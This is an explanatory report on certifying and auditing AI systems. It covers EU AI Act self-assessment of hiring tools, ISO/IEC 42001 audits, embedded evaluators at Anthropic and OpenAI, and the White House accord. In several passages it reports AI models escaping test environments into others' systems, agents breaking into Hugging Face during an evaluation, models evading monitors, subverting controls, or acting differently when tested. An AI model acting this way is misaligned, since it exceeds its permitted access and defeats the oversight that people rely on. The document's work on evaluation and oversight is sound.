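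Even so, a provider can fail the requirement today. The Act requires testing against metrics and thresholds set in advance, so a company that has no thresholds, or picks them after seeing the results, breaks the rules. A company that declares 92% when an authority's test finds 70% has made a false statement. A court is also unlikely to accept that a tool no better than drawing lots is "appropriate". Otherwise it is very hard to fail. A company with tool A can defend its choice of metric, and the authority would have to show that some other metric was the only reasonable one.

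Accuracy is also harder to judge in hiring than in scans, because employers almost never learn how a rejected applicant would have done the job. The label "suitable" usually records a recruiter's opinion, so a tool can score as very accurate by copying a biased recruiter.

The European Commission has asked the standards organisations for specifications on accuracy and, where justified, metrics suited to particular kinds of system. A standard that also has to cover exam marking, credit scoring and border control is unlikely to set a minimum score for CV tools. It could still require every provider to report the same few measures, including the share of suitable applicants missed in each group. Buyers could then compare tools even if none of them failed.

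Because the harmonised standards are late, a provider has no presumption of conformity and has to argue that its system's accuracy is appropriate instead of pointing to a standard. This makes compliance harder for an honest company but makes little difference to one that expects nobody to ask for its reasoning.

### The argument over self-assessment

The Act's recitals, the explanatory notes at its start, give the main reason for letting most providers assess their own systems. They say that professional certifiers' experience is in product safety and that these systems pose different kinds of risk, so outside assessment should be limited "at least in an initial phase". For example, a body that knows how to test lifts may not know how to tell whether a benefits system treats single mothers fairly.

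Medical device makers have to queue for certificates because the law requires more assessments than assessors can do. Requiring notified bodies to assess every hiring, credit and education system would create a similar queue, and the cost would fall hardest on small companies. A rushed or ignorant certifier could also make matters worse, because its number beside the mark would suggest a proper check when it had barely looked at the system. Supporters of self-assessment would rather spend the money on enforcement after sale, when an authority can look at how a system behaves with real people.

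The critics' best reply is that later enforcement works poorly for this kind of harm. Someone burned by a phone charger knows it and may complain, but someone whose CV scored 41 instead of 63 gets a rejection and may never learn of the error. New York relies on complaints too, and its enforcement department found far fewer problems than state auditors did. The AI Act does require providers to report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, but a provider first has to notice that its tool discriminates.

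Critics also object to how much the standards committees decide. How far error rates can fairly differ between men and women is partly a political question, and large companies have the most say on the committees. After an inquiry that covered how open and inclusive the process was, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission in November 2026 to be more transparent about how the standards are written (the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

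The consumer organisation BEUC said the Omnibus weakened key protections, while the industry groups CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE called it a missed chance to simplify further, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026).

The shortage of assessors is a good reason not to send every system to a notified body in 2027, but a weaker reason to send none outside biometrics, since a few hundred assessments of the most consequential tools would need far fewer people. Under the current rules, the mark will probably do little to help buyers tell good CV-screening tools from bad ones. The law requires it on all new ones, a careless provider can declare conformity as easily as a careful one, and few tools will fail on accuracy. The mark may still improve the worst tools, because some companies will test for bias for the first time when they have to write the results down.

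The Act lets the Commission move any of the other seven areas to the notified-body route without a new law, after considering how well internal control has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies. To judge how well internal control has worked, the Commission would need test results from a fair number of self-assessed systems, but the Act does not specify how many the authorities must test.

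## Certificates and outside audits at the leading AI developers

The AI Act's CE mark will cover a CV-screening tool but not the general-purpose model inside it. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable of these models, include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They can get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Since the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have also let outside evaluators work inside the company. These evaluators can find out much more than a certificate's auditor can, but the company still controls much of what they may publish.

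### What an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines by which an organisation controls its AI work. The organisation must assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, train its staff, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists possible controls on matters such as data quality and incident reporting. The organisation picks the ones its risk assessment calls for and justifies leaving out the rest.

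The auditor reads the documents, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether people follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit in each year between full audits.

Suppose a developer's policy requires a test of whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and allows release if the model scores below 40%. The auditor might pick three releases, ask for the test records and check that a named manager signed each one. If a record is missing, the developer has to explain why and repair the procedure. A developer that kept no records would fail, however cautious it was. The auditor does not have to rerun the test or decide whether 40% is a sensible limit, so a developer with a reckless limit could pass if its records were complete and signed.

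A company can earn ISO/IEC 42001 certification without anyone finding that its models are safe. TÜV Rheinland's approval of PIP's quality system was similar, but TÜV also had to examine the implant's design. ISO/IEC 42001 requires no equivalent examination of the model.

Companies hire private certifiers because ISO does not certify anyone itself. A further standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for these certifiers, including that they have auditors who understand AI. National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain and ANAB in the United States, can check certifiers against it. Unaccredited firms can also sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, so a customer should look for the name of an accreditation body as well as the certifier's.

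Customers should also read a certificate's scope. Amazon's cloud division announced a certificate in November 2024 that covered four services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from several developers. The certificate did not cover how those developers had trained their models. In January 2025 Anthropic announced that Schellman, an accredited American certifier, had certified its management system.

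Anthropic has since disclosed four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. These incidents do not make the certificate false, because the standard expects a company to investigate a failure and correct its procedures, and a company that does both can still have failures. The certificate probably helps most at a firm that had no incident procedure before it applied.

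### Why evaluators wanted to work inside the company

For several years, outsiders have tested models shortly before release. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it brought in teams to examine deception, offensive hacking and the planning of laboratory work, among other things. These tests examine the model itself, which an ISO auditor does not have to do.

Outside audits also have limits. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). METR hoped to find the upper limit of what the model could do, but the tasks were not hard enough. It concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on past trends and a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic.

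Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in models that deceive their developers, thinks testing the finished model comes too late. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), tests of the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally long before selling it, and the danger can depend on whether the company's monitors cover every use and how staff respond to a warning. Type examination of a toy misses what happens after the design stage, but much of the danger from AI may come before the product is sold.

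For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, a broader method than judging one product. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text that the models write while reasoning.

### METR's staff at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. The company announced on 15 October that a METR team had started. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable, but some of the relevant information could help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. The update says evaluators must have expertise in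 testing frontier models, hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six members of the METR team work on Anthropic's equipment in its offices, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in categories agreed in advance, but Anthropic decides what falls within them.

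These terms are better than the old ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that when METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Their only source was the internal version of the report. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's review.

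The deeper access produced its first results on 5 November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, which matters because very fast progress could outrun the company's safety work. The evaluators say they could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep rival developers from learning confidential information that would speed up their own work.

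That is a reasonable motive, which people worried about the pace of AI may share. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the judgement of the people who saw it mattered a lot, and outsiders cannot redo that judgement. METR did secure the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether they affected its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

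METR has also criticised Anthropic in public. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and found the evidence inadequate. A survey of how staff used the models had too small a sample and too few answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's report. It agreed because its own tests supported the conclusion and there were no public reports of the model automating a key field.

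Anthropic then planned corrections to the report. METR reviewed them, published both versions of its review, and promised another review if the public report differed in ways that mattered. Claude Opus 4.6, the model in question, was already on sale. In principle, a notified body that found a technical file inadequate would have had to withhold the certificate until the maker improved the file.

### OpenAI's four assessors

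Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge of employee-level access on 12 September. On 16 November the company named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has an agreed scope.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and can set its own priorities within that run. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes their subject as subversion, in which a model works against the controls on itself or its successors. They will ask whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it.

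Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, has a different job. It shares its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers to help them make improvements, although it will publish some of them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. He also cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

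Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest terms. From early December, Transluce's staff have six weeks to review how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. They see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with selected tests, many transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

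Transluce controls the text of its report but cannot publish results about the internal-only models. A safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full version. Withholding those results from the public seems backwards, since Apollo's main argument for working inside a company is that some of the worst risks arise before release. OpenAI might fairly answer that details of an unreleased model are among its most valuable secrets. It could still let Transluce publish a sentence on whether the problems in those models were worse than in the released ones.

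Under an unusual clause in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, Apollo's staff cannot publish information based on what OpenAI's employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule protects OpenAI against careless, mistaken remarks. But a worried engineer's remark may be the first sign of a problem, and Apollo might have no other way to prove it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

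NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the access Altman promised. Transluce itself says that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot because it is voluntary and the partners are credible, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow it with a broader assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

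### The White House accord

OpenAI presents its pilots as a way of meeting a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. According to Mascellino, the accord has four layers. The company sets up controls on its models, an internal team checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

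The accord had no deadlines until early December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX must each form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by 31 December 2026. By then they are also to announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting by that date.

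The commitments are voluntary. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December. The auditor also arrives, awkwardly, a month before the minimum standards it might use to judge the controls. This may be harmless if the auditor spends January learning how the company works, or even helps to expose weak drafts of the standards.

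"Auditor or evaluator" could mean a team like METR's, with months of access to internal models, or a firm that samples records as an ISO auditor does. A reader who learns that a company has "an independent auditor" will not know which kind it is unless the company publishes the terms of the engagement.

The table compares the arrangements. It uses Transluce's terms for OpenAI because they are the most complete. The other three assessors' terms differ in places.

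| | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the outsider | The company | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each staff member | Each company |
| Who pays | The company | Anthropic supplies equipment and office space | Transluce takes no fee. OpenAI covers computing, devices and office space | Each company hires its own auditor |
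| What the outsider sees | Policies, staff and a sample of records | Internal tools, with access like that of Anthropic's risk teams | A few models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Enough to assess whether controls work, with no detail on access |
| Who may publish | The company usually shows only the certificate | METR, with no veto for Anthropic | Transluce, but nothing on internal-only models | The board committee gets the reports |
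| What the company may redact | It need not publish the audit report | Information in agreed categories, as Anthropic interprets them | Intellectual property and other non-public information | The published commitments do not say |
| After a bad finding | The company corrects the fault or can lose the certificate | METR can publish it, and Anthropic decides what to change | The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee gets the full report | The board committee sees that the company fixes the problem |

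The certificate carries the clearest penalty but involves the least scrutiny of the models. METR and Transluce can examine the models in far more depth, but neither can stop a release.

### Proposals for levels of assurance and licensed verifiers

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote outside audits of frontier developers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper the institute published in January 2026, Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors spend a limited time on particular systems and rely a good deal on what the company shows them. At the highest, they check continuously, with methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as an early goal for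 the most advanced.

The levels would show readers how thoroughly the outside auditor looked, which the CE mark does not. An auditor at the lowest level would probably have missed PIP's hidden gel, but anyone who saw "level 1" beside a certificate would know that the audit could not rule out that sort of fraud.

A level describes the audit, but buyers could easily mistake it for a grade of safety. A company might get a very thorough audit that finds serious problems, then advertise the high level. AVERI's scale would need a rule that companies may quote the level only together with the findings. Another objection is that deep access creates more ways for secrets to leak. Anthropic and OpenAI have partly answered it by requiring outsiders to work on site, on company devices. A harder objection to answer is that methods for the highest level are still largely undeveloped. At that level, an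 auditor would need to know, for instance, that the company had no undisclosed large model in training.

Other proposals concern who authorises the auditor. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposes that governments set the outcomes they want and license private firms to regulate towards them. AI companies would have to buy the services of one of these firms, which the government would supervise and could strip of their licences. California's SB 813, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed a voluntary version in which the state's attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI systems. A developer with a certificate would gain a defence against lawsuits over injuries its system caused.

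Supporters argue that private firms can hire specialists and change their methods faster than a government agency can. Governments do struggle to compete with AI companies for staff. The main objection, familiar from the notified bodies, is that the most lenient verifier will attract the developers that most need a strict one. Supporters reply that the state can withdraw a lenient verifier's licence, but that works only if the state notices the leniency.

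If the harm in question is a rare catastrophe, the state would be very slow to identify a lax verifier from results alone. Suppose that a strict verifier's clients have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a lax verifier's clients a 1 in 1,000 chance. Over ten years, the strict verifier has a 99.9% chance of a clean record and the lax one a 99% chance. A clean record is only about 1.01 times as likely for the strict verifier, so it would give the state almost no evidence of which kind it was dealing with. The state would have to repeat some of the verifiers' tests, as the engineering colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat. To do that, it would need some of the expert staff whose scarcity was the reason for using private firms.

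The legal defence in SB 813 might leave an injured person with nobody to sue, because it would protect the developer. Patients sued TÜV because PIP had no money left, whereas the leading AI developers could pay. However, careful companies may not bother with a voluntary scheme that offers them nothing. Protection from lawsuits is worth most to companies that expect to be sued, much as TRUSTe's seal attracted the wrong websites. The certifier would have to be strict enough to turn those companies away.

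Public money might make evaluators less dependent on developers. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to have a proposal ready by 15 December 2026 on how governments could fund embedded evaluators and secure their access and independence. A common fund that assigned evaluators at random, as in Gujarat, would prevent companies from choosing their own. But there are so few qualified evaluators that random assignment would often pick from the same two or three organisations.

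### What an AI certificate would need to state

A certifier can test a charger's insulation by applying a voltage, but there is no comparable test for the risk that people lose control of a frontier AI model. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on them. The companies' safety claims are also too general for an outsider to verify or disprove.

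Cotra therefore wants evaluators to produce much more public evidence before anyone talks about verification. Other companies could then test whether a method works for them, and outside scientists could judge both the companies and the evaluators. Cotra accepts that full openness is impossible, as the redactions at Anthropic show.

A company and an outside evaluator can disagree even about how the company's own standard applies. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A pass-or-fail certificate would hide this disagreement. A certificate should instead give the exact wording of the threshold, the measurements and their results, and any point on which the evaluator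 and the company differ.

Models also change faster than auditors publish reviews. METR published its review of the February risk report on 8 May. On 9 June it summarised its tests of Mythos 5, which solved some tasks that no public model in METR's earlier tests had managed. A reader relying on the May review in June would have had a fair account of Opus 4.6 but no information about Mythos 5.

A certificate should name each model version it covers, including internal ones, and give the dates of the assessment. It should also say which changes would end its validity, such as further training, access to new tools or use in a new setting, and whether the company can make such changes without telling the evaluator. This would be inconvenient for a company that updates its models often, but the evaluator could reduce the burden by repeating a short set of tests on each version and doing the full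 assessment only after large changes.

Test results also depend on how the evaluator uses the model. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, has pointed out that an AI agent is a model plus surrounding software, and that better software can let a weaker model beat a stronger one (reported in EconoTimes). An evaluator who tests only the model may therefore miss part of what the finished agent can do.

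The number of attempts also affects what an evaluation finds. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, an evaluator who tries once will probably see a failure. One who tries ten times has a 40% chance of seeing at least one success, and one who tries a hundred times is almost certain to see one. A certificate should state the prompts, tools, budget and number of attempts the evaluator used, and whether anyone tried hard to get the best performance out of the model. It should also include statements like METR's that it could not set an upper limit for Mythos 5.

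The same caution applies when a test finds nothing. If a model never tries to evade its monitors in 300 test runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A company that ran the model 100,000 times a day could face up to about 1,000 attempts daily. The test therefore supports the claim "no attempts in 300 runs" but not the much broader claim "the model does not evade monitoring."

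Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. The certificate should state whether the evaluator looked for signs of this and whether it examined records of ordinary use, as Apollo plans to do at OpenAI.

The last difficulty is whether the evaluators are independent. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Apollo had carried out joint research with OpenAI before becoming one of its assessors. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has.

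METR's record is some evidence of its independence, because a captive evaluator is unlikely to have published the May review. But in both reviews of Anthropic's arguments about automated research, METR criticised the reasoning and then agreed that the risk was low. That could be because the risk was low, or because METR was reluctant to give very bad news. Readers cannot tell which from the published reviews, particularly where the evidence is redacted.

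Evaluators without ties to AI developers may have less expertise, since people who understand frontier models have often worked with the companies that build them. Anthropic is also using Accenture, a large consulting firm, which is less likely to share an office with AI researchers but depends on corporate clients for its income. Disclosing ties is more practical than requiring evaluators to have none. A certificate could list payments, free computing, shares, recent jobs and close personal ties, and whether the company approved the individual evaluators. Transluce plans to document the conditions of its work using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which would make such disclosures easier to compare.

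The certificate should also state when the evaluator's access ends and who can end it sooner. Readers could then tell whether an evaluator left because it had finished its work or because the company had asked it to leave.
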